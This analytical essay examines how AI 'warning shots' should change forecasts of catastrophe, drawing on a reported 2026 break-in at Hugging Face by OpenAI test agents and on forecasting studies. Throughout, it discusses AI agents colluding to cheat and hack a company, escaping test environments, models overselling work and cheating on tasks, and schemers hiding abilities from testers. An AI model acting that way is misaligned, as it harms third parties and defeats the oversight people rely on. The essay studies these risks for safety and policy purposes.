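Less dramatic behaviour can also be evidence about several things. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote that the models he uses oversell their work, play down problems and often cheat on very hard tasks. He treats this as some evidence about how alignment will go, as evidence about how sloppy AI companies will be when they are in a rush, and perhaps as evidence about how far to trust their descriptions of their own models.

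"The evidential effect" therefore combines several effects. Each condition has its own likelihood ratio and its own influence on catastrophe, and learning about one can change the inference about another. Suppose that with safeguards off, an incident has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 70% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who learns that the safeguards were off should then raise her probability of hard alignment only from 0.4 to 0.46, because the missing safeguards made an incident likely even if alignment is easy. But she has also learned that a leading developer ran such a test without safeguards, which may raise her estimate of catastrophe for a different reason. Two forecasters could report the same evidential effect while one thinks that alignment research is failing and the other thinks that companies need security inspections.

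### When a shot is reassuring

A likelihood ratio can also be below 1. If a warning shot had a 20% chance of occurring when alignment is hard and a 60% chance when it is easy, seeing one would lower the probability of hard alignment from 0.4 to 0.18. If the response did not change, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 0.093.

One argument for reading a warning shot this way is that a misaligned system that could seize power would hide its abilities until it was ready to use them. So a system that displays dangerous abilities is probably either aligned or too weak to succeed.

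Whether this works depends on how the abilities were discovered. In another example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 equally capable systems are aligned, 20 are misaligned and rash, and 20 are misaligned and patient enough to hide it.

| | All systems | Show the ability when testers ask | Escape unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60 | 54 | 3 |
| Misaligned and rash | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Misaligned and patient | 20 | 6 | 1 |
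| Total | 100 | 78 | 16 |

Among systems that show the ability when asked, the misaligned share falls from 40% to 31%, which is mildly reassuring. It falls because patient systems tend to hide the ability. Among systems that escape unasked, the misaligned share rises to 81%. An escape makes it less likely that the system is patient, but that is little comfort when the system is very probably misaligned. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to an unasked escape, because OpenAI's testers wanted the models to hack but not to hack a real company.

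The other half of the argument, that the system must be too weak to succeed, is more plausible but supports only a limited conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares accept it in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that any AI disaster that could serve as a warning will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. They rightly take no comfort from this, since developers are likely to build stronger systems with similar methods.

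A related argument is that early attempts to seize power will come from systems that overrate their chances. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected attempts at extermination to have a decent chance of failing, because the AI systems most able to exterminate humanity would have the least need to. Errors of judgement could also make early attempts more likely to fail. Suppose 100 misaligned systems each need ten years of preparation before they can win, but their estimates of the time needed scatter around ten years with a standard deviation of two years. The system with the lowest estimate will typically move after about five years, and probably fail.

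This is a reason to expect a warning, but it doesn't make the warning good news. The system that failed was the worst judge of the 100, so its failure is weak evidence that the others would fail. An attempt is also more likely if many systems are misaligned than if few are, so the likelihood ratio is above 1.

The argument also assumes many systems that make independent mistakes, but copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Developers may also remove the rash systems. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be* argues that companies that catch an AI scheming, or pretending to be aligned so that it can gain power later, will stop deploying it, train the behaviour away or convince the AI that scheming isn't worthwhile. Scheming would then first arise in models roughly capable enough to succeed at it.

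People also take comfort when an incident does little harm. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says that inquiries into industrial accidents keep finding earlier near misses that people ignored because nothing terrible followed and they decided the danger was overblown. That inference is sound only if whatever limited the harm will limit it next time. Booth pointed out that the same behaviour as in the Hugging Face case could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid.

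### One test result, several updates

Much of the alarming behaviour comes from tests, where the setup can produce the behaviour. In a well-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired as it tried to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), researchers told the model to use TaskRabbit, gave it an account and a false identity, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The excuse is common online, and chatbots improvise plausible text. If any competent chatbot would have told this lie in this setup, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This objection is weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had suggested that target to the models.

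Even a well-designed test may not separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, concedes in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) that its tests mix the two and that they are hard to disentangle. A higher score might mean that a newer model is more inclined to scheme, or just better at it. Apollo also expects the most capable models to realise increasingly often that they are being tested, which makes the results less useful.

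Suppose a model misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested. One forecaster might think it is playing the role the scenario suggests, and hardly change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Another might think a model willing to misbehave while its developers watch would do worse in private, and raise hers. A third might think a patient schemer would have behaved well, and lower his estimate of hidden scheming. To tell which of them is right, researchers would also need to observe the model when it doesn't suspect a test.

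Researchers have drawn different conclusions from recent models. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, reports that the safety researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected, though the low end of his range for existential risk is still 5%. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers its author's estimate from about 25% to about 15% for the probability of scheming in the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold. Greenblatt calls current models "pretty misaligned", but he blames badly designed training rewards more than any coherent hostile goal, and he gives a 70% chance that the problems he describes will shrink greatly within a year.

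These views are more compatible than they look, because a model can be sloppy and dishonest about its work without secretly planning to gain power. A forecaster who treats "alignment is hard" as a single hypothesis has to decide which problem she means before she can say how much a test result should change her estimate.

### Warnings that stop being news

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unmistakable sign of danger while AI is still weak enough to be safe. They also expect people to misread any signs that do appear. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might conclude that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and rush to use AI to build better defences. Such an attack would indeed be stronger evidence about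 misuse than about alignment.

*The Lemoine Effect* argues that alarms lose their force through early use. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. On this account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. Society then gets used to dismissing that alarm and continues to do so even after the technology has improved. The mistake is to assume that the alarm's likelihood ratio stays fixed. A weak chatbot trained on human writing may claim to be conscious whether or not it is, so the claim is almost worthless as evidence. The same kind of alarm about a much more capable system might deserve a different ratio, which people would have to work out afresh.

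They wrote in 2025 that when AIs next tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". That forecast has done badly so far, since the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's six further disclosures were major news, as CBS News' coverage shows. Their doubts about how clear a warning shot would be have held up better, since people have interpreted a single break-in in so many ways.

If escape attempts become routine, they will no longer be warning shots, because a warning shot by definition alarms many people. Each attempt could still be as informative about alignment as the earlier ones that made headlines, but a forecaster who updates only on warning shots would miss that information.

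## What a warning shot changes through the responses to it

Apart from any damage the incident does directly, the causal effect of a warning shot depends on how people respond. An escape attempt that nobody hears about, for example, can't make anyone safer, however much it reveals. The effect is roughly how much the shot raises the probability of an effective response, multiplied by how much risk such a response removes.

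In the worked model, a shot adds 0.4 to the probability of a strong response. In worlds with a shot, a strong response lowers the risk by 0.175, half of the 0.35 that would remain if every response were weak. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.175 gives 0.070, the same reduction as before. The multiplication is exact because every response in the model is either strong or weak. Real responses vary by degree, so for them it is only a rough guide.

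The answer is sensitive to both factors. The variations below are invented, like the model's own figures:

| | Added probability of a strong response | What a strong response does to the risk | Causal effect in worlds with a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked model | 0.4 | Cuts it by 50% | −0.070 |
| Shots rarely move anyone | 0.05 | Cuts it by 50% | −0.009 |
| People act on the wrong problem | 0.4 | Cuts it by 10% | −0.014 |
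| Strong responses backfire | 0.4 | Raises it by 20% | +0.028 |

The word "added" matters. If Congress would have passed the same law at the same time anyway, the shot gets no credit for it.

### From an incident to a lower risk

For an incident to reduce the risk of catastrophe, people have to notice it, attribute it to AI, read it as a sign of worse to come, and respond in time with measures that work. All five steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply, each conditional on the steps before it. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance, all five succeed about 6.6% of the time. Making the four likely steps certain would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the chance of the unlikely step would raise it to 13%. So making an incident more widely known achieves little if nobody has a workable policy ready.

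The people an incident alarms may not be the ones who can do anything about it, and plenty of incidents alarm hardly anyone.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can go wrong at the start. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found that around 1,200 AI agents in separate test environments had used a message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to spot this, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board.

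The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered the break-in, but that the governor signed a weaker one after industry lobbying. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Forecasts of the next warning shot therefore depend partly on what companies will disclose.

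Attribution was fairly quick in this case. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Attribution could be much harder after a pandemic. A pathogen designed with AI help might look natural, and the company whose chatbot helped might have no record of it or prefer to keep quiet.

People who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about what they mean. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. One person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. He was writing about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed some users in 2023 but amused many others.

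Timing is a particular problem for legislation. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on advanced AI before the US Congress in early December, and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress somehow passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

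Finally, the measures have to work. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. That seems sensible, but nobody can order a shutdown before somebody notices a problem, and OpenAI had been overlooking signs of this one since late May. Booth reports that OpenAI didn't monitor models under evaluation by default, so better monitoring would probably help more than a switch for this kind of incident. Monitoring might not be enough for later incidents. The OpenAI employee said it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wants people to prepare for a world where even best practices fail.

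### Soares's argument from COVID

Many people expect a bad enough incident to bring regulation, or at least to make companies more careful. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Ortutay and colleagues that the break-in would pressure OpenAI and its competitors to test more rigorously and work harder on containment before releasing systems. Companies can do this without waiting for legislation, so it is perhaps the most plausible quick benefit.

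Nate Soares has argued that people hope for too much from warning shots. In early 2021 he advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments act sensibly about biological risks, as practice for AI. COVID had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If that couldn't lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, he saw little hope of coordination on AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he reported that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing".

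His comparison is meant to favour the optimists. Public money pays for much of this biological research, and he says its main supporters are a few researchers who think it's cool. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. If governments failed at the easier task, he sees little reason to expect them to succeed with AI.

Soares has some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers were too junior in 2021 and will have more influence by the time AI becomes urgent, but he doubts that good advisers matter very much. He thinks anyone relying on governments should explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

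People who replied to him disputed both his account of events and the lesson he drew from it. One, who had followed the removal of $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan, blamed the cut on weak grassroots support and competing priorities. Another pointed out that Congress had still approved smaller sums. A British commenter had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Others listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and loose Soviet nuclear weapons. Governments acted on some of these threats before any disaster occurred.

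COVID is also a weaker test than Soares suggests, because the origin of the virus remains unsettled. It was a clear warning about pandemics but a disputed one about laboratory research, so campaigners for a ban had trouble attributing the pandemic to that research. The preparedness money is better evidence for him, since that dispute didn't stand in its way. "Approximately nothing" is also slightly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause came five years after the pandemic began and fell far short of a global ban, so it roughly fits a weaker version of Soares's claim.

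One of his defenders in the replies argued instead that AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so they could respond to a warning shot as well as they did to Y2K and still fail. This argument concerns how much risk a good response removes, not how likely one is, which was the point of the COVID argument. A forecaster could therefore accept either argument without the other.

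### What the September 11 attacks changed

Those who replied to Soares also cited the attacks of September 11, 2001, and researchers have measured some of what followed. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that Americans flew less afterwards and drove more on interstate highways for about a year. In every month of that year, there were more fatal crashes than in previous years. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the roads because they avoided flying.

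His evidence that the attacks caused this is the timing and the comparison with earlier years. It is fairly persuasive, though other things changed in late 2001 too, including the economy.

Two months after the attacks, Congress passed a law that put the federal government in charge of screening passengers and required the screening of all checked bags. Few people doubt that the attacks caused the law, but the law's own effects are harder to establish because the attacks affected every airport at the same time. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) isolates the effect of baggage screening by using differences in when airports introduced it. It finds that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%.

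So a shock can produce a large response within weeks, and part of that response can lead to deaths. Neither study estimates how many attacks the new security measures prevented, and without that number nobody can work out the net effect on risk. Researchers would probably face the same problem after an AI warning shot. They could count new rules and cancelled releases long before they could tell whether catastrophe had become less likely.

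### A race in which the warning cancels out

Rivalry could defeat a warning even if everyone heeds it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan imagines two rivals close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, p the probability that it turns out aligned, C the cost of disaster to each player, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

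- Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)C − I
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)C

The disaster term, C, is the same in both payoffs, because a misaligned AGI would hurt both players no matter who built it. Subtracting one payoff from the other cancels C and leaves pV − I. Deploying first is therefore better whenever pV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

With invented figures of V = 100, I = 5 and p = 0.5:

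| Cost of disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | −20 | 45 |
| 200 | −55 | −100 | 45 |

In the second row, a player deploys despite expecting to lose 55, because the alternative is to lose 100. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A warning shot that convinces both players they would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 40 moves them into this region without slowing either down.

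A warning shot may make rivals speed up if each trusts its own safety work more than the other's. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 0.4 chance. Going first then also reduces the chance of disaster by 0.1, which matters more when disaster is worse. The advantage of going first is 49 if the harm from disaster is 40, and 65 if the harm is 200, so a player has more reason to hurry if the warning makes it expect a worse disaster.

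Tan states several of his assumptions openly. His model has two players who care only about expected value and would lose the same amount in a disaster. He argues that adding more players would not change the result. He also assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't, which I think is the assumption many informal versions of this argument depend on most.

If both players held back, each would get zero, which is much better than −55. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, so a warning shot that makes disaster look worse could help the players cooperate. Whether a warning shot slows the race therefore depends on whether the rivals can still agree to stop.

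Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, whereas incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are mainly evidence of how likely one is. That changes p, which doesn't cancel out of the comparison. If both players lower p from 0.5 to 0.25, the advantage of going first falls from 45 to 20, and it disappears only when p drops below 0.05. The comparison also holds p fixed, so it leaves out any safety that a delay might add.

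Liability rules and shared winnings would slow this race by changing the payoffs. Under Tan's liability rule, a developer would put up money before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be twice C for developers to choose what society as a whole would choose. Nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still help. If the rivals split the winnings equally, neither gains by going first.

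### Tracing the responses of 2026

US policymakers were already acting on AI before the break-in, so any estimate of what the break-in added has to take that activity as its baseline. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on vetting AI models for national security. The same month, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

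In June, the Commerce Department also responded quickly to a different discovery by putting export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

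There is good evidence that the break-in led OpenAI to tighten its controls, because the company said within days that it was responding to the incident. Outsiders can't tell how much risk those controls remove.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, is a less clear case. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that they had probably been working on it already. The break-in may have affected when they introduced the bill and how many people paid attention to it more than whether they wrote it.

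The sponsors of later bills cited such incidents as reasons to act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He has since introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

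Politicians tend to cite whatever is in the news, so their stated reasons are fairly weak evidence. The contents of the SAFE AI Act are stronger evidence, because two of its provisions closely fit the Hugging Face case. One would have government evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally. The other would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

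The treatment of state laws has changed as well. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But other events between June and December may also have contributed to it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing whistleblowers as well as the summer's incidents (ARI, 2026). OpenAI disclosed six more cases that month, and Democrats won back Congress in November. The break-in's effect is hard to isolate because there is no United States without it to compare against, whereas researchers studying airport security could compare airports that had started screening with airports that hadn't.

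The White House, meanwhile, announced an executive order and an accord with the industry at the end of September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). By December the force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. It moved much faster than Congress, where none of the three bills had become law. It is hard to say how much the break-in contributed to this response.

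### Responses that miss the danger

A warning shot can also prompt people to fix the wrong thing. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about an AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Some of the failures were mundane. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Requiring the same for dangerous tests would be cheap and would have made this escape much harder, but it would do little about a model that misbehaves after release.

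A weak law can do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He fears that passing it would close a rare opening for regulation. If he is right, and if Congress would otherwise have passed something stronger later, the warning shot would have made a strong response less likely. In the worked model, the probability of a strong response after a shot would then be below 0.1, and the shot would raise the risk of catastrophe.

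## What forecasters' conditional estimates have measured

The worked model has a separate number for each effect of a warning shot only because its inputs are invented. Real forecasters have mostly estimated only the combined effect. The main evidence comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. The fieldwork ran from May 2022 to October 2023, so participants were imagining warning shots well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

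### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Half of the 22 participants, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, were concerned about AI. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate of its probability by 2100 was 25% among the concerned participants and 0.1% among the sceptics.

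The participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might change these estimates. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour each. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers didn't ask how likely catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. They calculated that from the other answers:

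P(U given no W) = (P(U) − P(W) × P(U given W)) / (1 − P(W))

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the probability of the event at 35%, and the probability of catastrophe given the event at 28%. Her probability of catastrophe without the event must then be 15.7%, even if she has never estimated it.

Three of the events are warning shots in the sense used here:

- **One disaster:** an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days.
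- **Escalating disasters:** AI causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage within three days, and within three years of that, at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Dangerous abilities:** the testing group METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

All three had a deadline of 2030. The medians were:

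| Event and time spent | Concerned: event | Catastrophe if it happens | If not | Sceptics: event | Catastrophe if it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster, ten minutes | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| Escalating disasters, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| Escalating disasters, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous abilities, ten minutes | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
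| Dangerous abilities, one hour | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The disaster questions set a threshold too high to include the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't even trigger the disclosure laws in California and New York. These estimates are therefore of little use for judging how far anyone should update on an incident of that size.

Comparing group medians can also mislead when each median comes from a different person. In the last row, the concerned group's median is 25% if METR finds dangerous abilities, the same as its unconditional median. Yet eight of the eleven members would raise their estimates after such a finding, and only three would lower them. The median update was a rise from 22.9% to 30.5%.

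### Two readings of the question

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read the wording in two ways. They could give an "all-else-equal" forecast, which isolates the event's own influence on the risk, or an "all-things-considered" forecast, which also includes whatever the event would reveal about the world in 2030. The first is close to interventional conditioning and the second is observational conditioning. The researchers "believe most participants were doing the latter" and conclude that they can't say much about whether participants thought any particular event would be good or bad in itself.

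That judgement is probably right, but the reasoning they quote for it comes from a question about economic growth. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate to perhaps 25% on learning that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year, because very powerful AI would then have existed for a while without killing everyone. That participant treated growth as evidence about the risk, not as something that reduces it. Participants may well have reasoned the same way about warning shots. But a disaster is much more likely than a boom to make people think about what governments would do next, so some participants may have considered the consequences of a warning shot instead.

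"All else equal" is also a risky phrase for the causal reading. The researchers meant it to cover everything the event brings about, but a forecaster who took it literally might hold governments' reactions fixed too, and that removes the main way a warning shot could reduce risk. With the illustrative numbers of the worked model, one forecaster with one set of beliefs could give any of these answers:

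| What she imagines | Probability of catastrophe | Change from 0.193 |
|---|---|---|
| She learns of a shot, and people respond to it | 0.2625 | +0.069 |
| Something makes a shot happen, and people respond to it | 0.1725 | −0.021 |
| She learns of a shot but forgets that people will respond | 0.3325 | +0.139 |
| A shot happens, but she keeps both difficulty and the response as she expected them before | 0.193 | 0 |

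Someone who saw only the answers would think that four people disagreed about AI.

### The estimate that reversed

The concerned group started with a 25% probability of catastrophe. Its median estimate if escalating disasters happened was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the one-hour version. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the 17% with an initial 28.4%, but that was the group's mean, so the comparison overstates the fall. The sceptics' estimates rose in both versions, and rose more in the one-hour version.

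The extra time might explain the reversal. A worried person with ten minutes might think mainly about how dangerous AI must be if it has killed 100,000 people, and with an hour might also consider what governments would do next. If so, the short version measured mostly the evidential effect, and the long version also measured the causal effect.

The published results fit this story but don't establish it. Eight of the eleven concerned participants answered the short version; six would have become more worried and two less. Seven answered the long version; three would have become more worried and four less. At least four people must have answered both, but the published counts don't show how many did or whether any of them changed direction. Suppose seven of the eleven always thought escalating disasters would be bad news, and the other four always thought they would be good news. If six of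 the seven and two of the four answered the short version, and three of the seven and all of the four answered the long one, the counts would match the published ones without anyone having changed their mind.

The wording also changed slightly in mid-May, when the researchers added clarifications to the long version but kept the same thresholds and dates. Harm would count if AI acted autonomously or if the harm would have been impossible without major advances in AI. Harm from a terrorist's use of AI to build a far deadlier bioweapon would therefore count, but harm from the drones already used in Ukraine would not. Damage meant economic damage, which excluded a fall in a company's share price.

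These clarifications could have moved the estimates either way. A participant who had been imagining rogue AI might have read about the terrorist, seen the disasters as weaker evidence about alignment, and lowered her estimate. But one who had been imagining a stock market crash now had to imagine something worse, and might have raised hers.

A mixture of readings could also have produced the reversal. Suppose all the forecasters hold the beliefs in the worked model. If six of eight answer observationally and two interventionally, their median is 0.2625, above the unconditional 0.193. If three of seven answer observationally and four interventionally, the median is 0.1725, below it. The group would appear to have changed its mind about warning shots only because a few people read the question differently.

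The fall to 17% is surprising because the question assumes a second, larger disaster within three years of the first, which means the response to the first was not enough to prevent it. That should make forecasters more pessimistic about the response to the second. Perhaps some participants thought that only a catastrophe on that scale would persuade governments to act.

The seven individual answers to the long version ranged from 6% to 90%, so one person near the middle changing their mind could move the median a long way. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a reason to doubt how robust any of the conditional forecasts are, which is the safest conclusion to draw.

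Participants also answered the question about dangerous abilities for both lengths of time, and the result didn't reverse. In both cases, more of the concerned participants would have raised their estimates than lowered them. So more time doesn't reliably turn a warning into a reason to lower estimates.

### Why a warning made some people less worried

An estimate that falls after a warning shot looks like a sign that the forecaster expects a good response. The reasons participants gave on the question about dangerous abilities suggest otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues list four reasons why some concerned participants thought the finding would lower the risk:

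| Reason for a lower estimate | Type of effect |
|---|---|
| The finding would trigger a policy response | Causal |
| If testers can detect these abilities, the AI may be aligned | Evidential |
| The finding would suggest that people are running effective tests | Evidential |
| Surviving the demonstration would suggest that people can contain dangerous systems during testing | Evidential |

Only the policy response would result from the finding. The others are facts about the AI or its testers that would already be true when METR announced its result. Good testing does reduce risk, but if the tests were good before the announcement, the announcement only reveals that.

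The largest fall came from a participant with the pseudonym Ume, who estimated a 60% chance of catastrophe, but only 3% if METR reported the dangerous abilities. Ume thought that a misaligned system with these abilities would be unlikely to show them to testers, and that testers would be foolish to give it the chance, so a system that did show them would probably be aligned. This reason for finding a warning shot reassuring would apply equally if every government ignored METR's announcement, so treating Ume's fall of 57 percentage points as the benefit of regulation would be a serious mistake.

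Other participants raised their estimates because of what the warning shot would reveal. One, called Xander, went from 35% to 45% because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner than expected. A sceptic called Kim went from 0.02% to 5%, partly out of fear that one mistake or one malicious person could release a self-copying AI that nobody could track down.

Riley, another concerned participant, described both effects. The finding would make an adequate policy response more likely, but it would also mean less time was left. Riley couldn't say which effect was larger, writing, "I don't know how it all washes out." This is a reasonable position, but the study's format allowed only one number.

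At least one participant had left responses out of their original overall estimate. This person lowered it from 21% to 18% during the project after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted that "I did not really include this as part of my original model". The researchers also noticed that concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their estimates, yet a few of them cut their estimates substantially when policymakers began paying attention to AI that spring. General political interest may matter more than any particular law. People may also underrate responses they are only imagining, in which case their conditional estimates for warning shots would be too high.

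### The conditional trees survey

The second study, by McCaslin and colleagues, counted only near-extinction as catastrophe, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The researchers asked eight superforecasters and eleven experts for careful estimates on a selection of their 75 questions. The superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%.

The two studies are not independent. All eight superforecasters had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the researchers drew the experts from its list of candidates. The studies may agree just because the same people gave consistent answers.

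The relative risks for the questions closest to warning shots were:

| Supposed event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over administrative power (by 2030) | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| A warning shot involving deceptive AI (by 2030) | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | no estimate | 23.2 |

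For administrative power, a relative risk of 1.9 would raise the experts' average of 17% to about 32%. The superforecasters' relative risk of 13.4 would raise 0.25% to only about 3.4%. The experts had less room for a large ratio, since a relative risk of just under 6 would raise 17% to 100%.

Only four to six experts answered each question, because the researchers saved the experts' time by giving each of them a random three or six of the thirteen questions in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues report that the question about administrative power, like many others that scored well, did so partly because of one strongly positive opinion. In a hypothetical group of six, if five experts think a warning shot makes no difference to the risk and the sixth thinks it multiplies the risk by 6.4, the average multiplier is 1.9.

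The relative risks also don't show why the event and extinction go together, since the links in the trees need not be causal. If AI systems had stopped many people from voting or frozen their bank accounts, that would be strong evidence that people were losing control. It might also make it harder for them to regain control, because people who can't vote or reach their bank accounts would struggle to organise against the AI systems. So a forecaster who isolated the causal effect of this event might still find that it raises the risk of extinction.

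### Will Aldred's question

When the results came out, a reader, Will Aldred, told the researchers he was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. This ratio is higher than 1.9 because he was comparing a shot with no shot. He accepted that a shot would suggest a more dangerous world, but said it could also spur AI companies, policymakers and the public to act, and he didn't think it was obvious which effect would be larger. He wondered whether the experts expected little response of this kind or hadn't considered it.

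Avital Morris, who worked on both studies, replied that the sample was very small and that experts might expect this kind of warning shot to provoke little useful reaction, or to be especially hard to recover from. She then pointed to the adversarial collaboration, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with the experts. She wrote that if escalating disasters happened, the concerned group's estimate of doom would be lower, mostly for the reasons Aldred had given.

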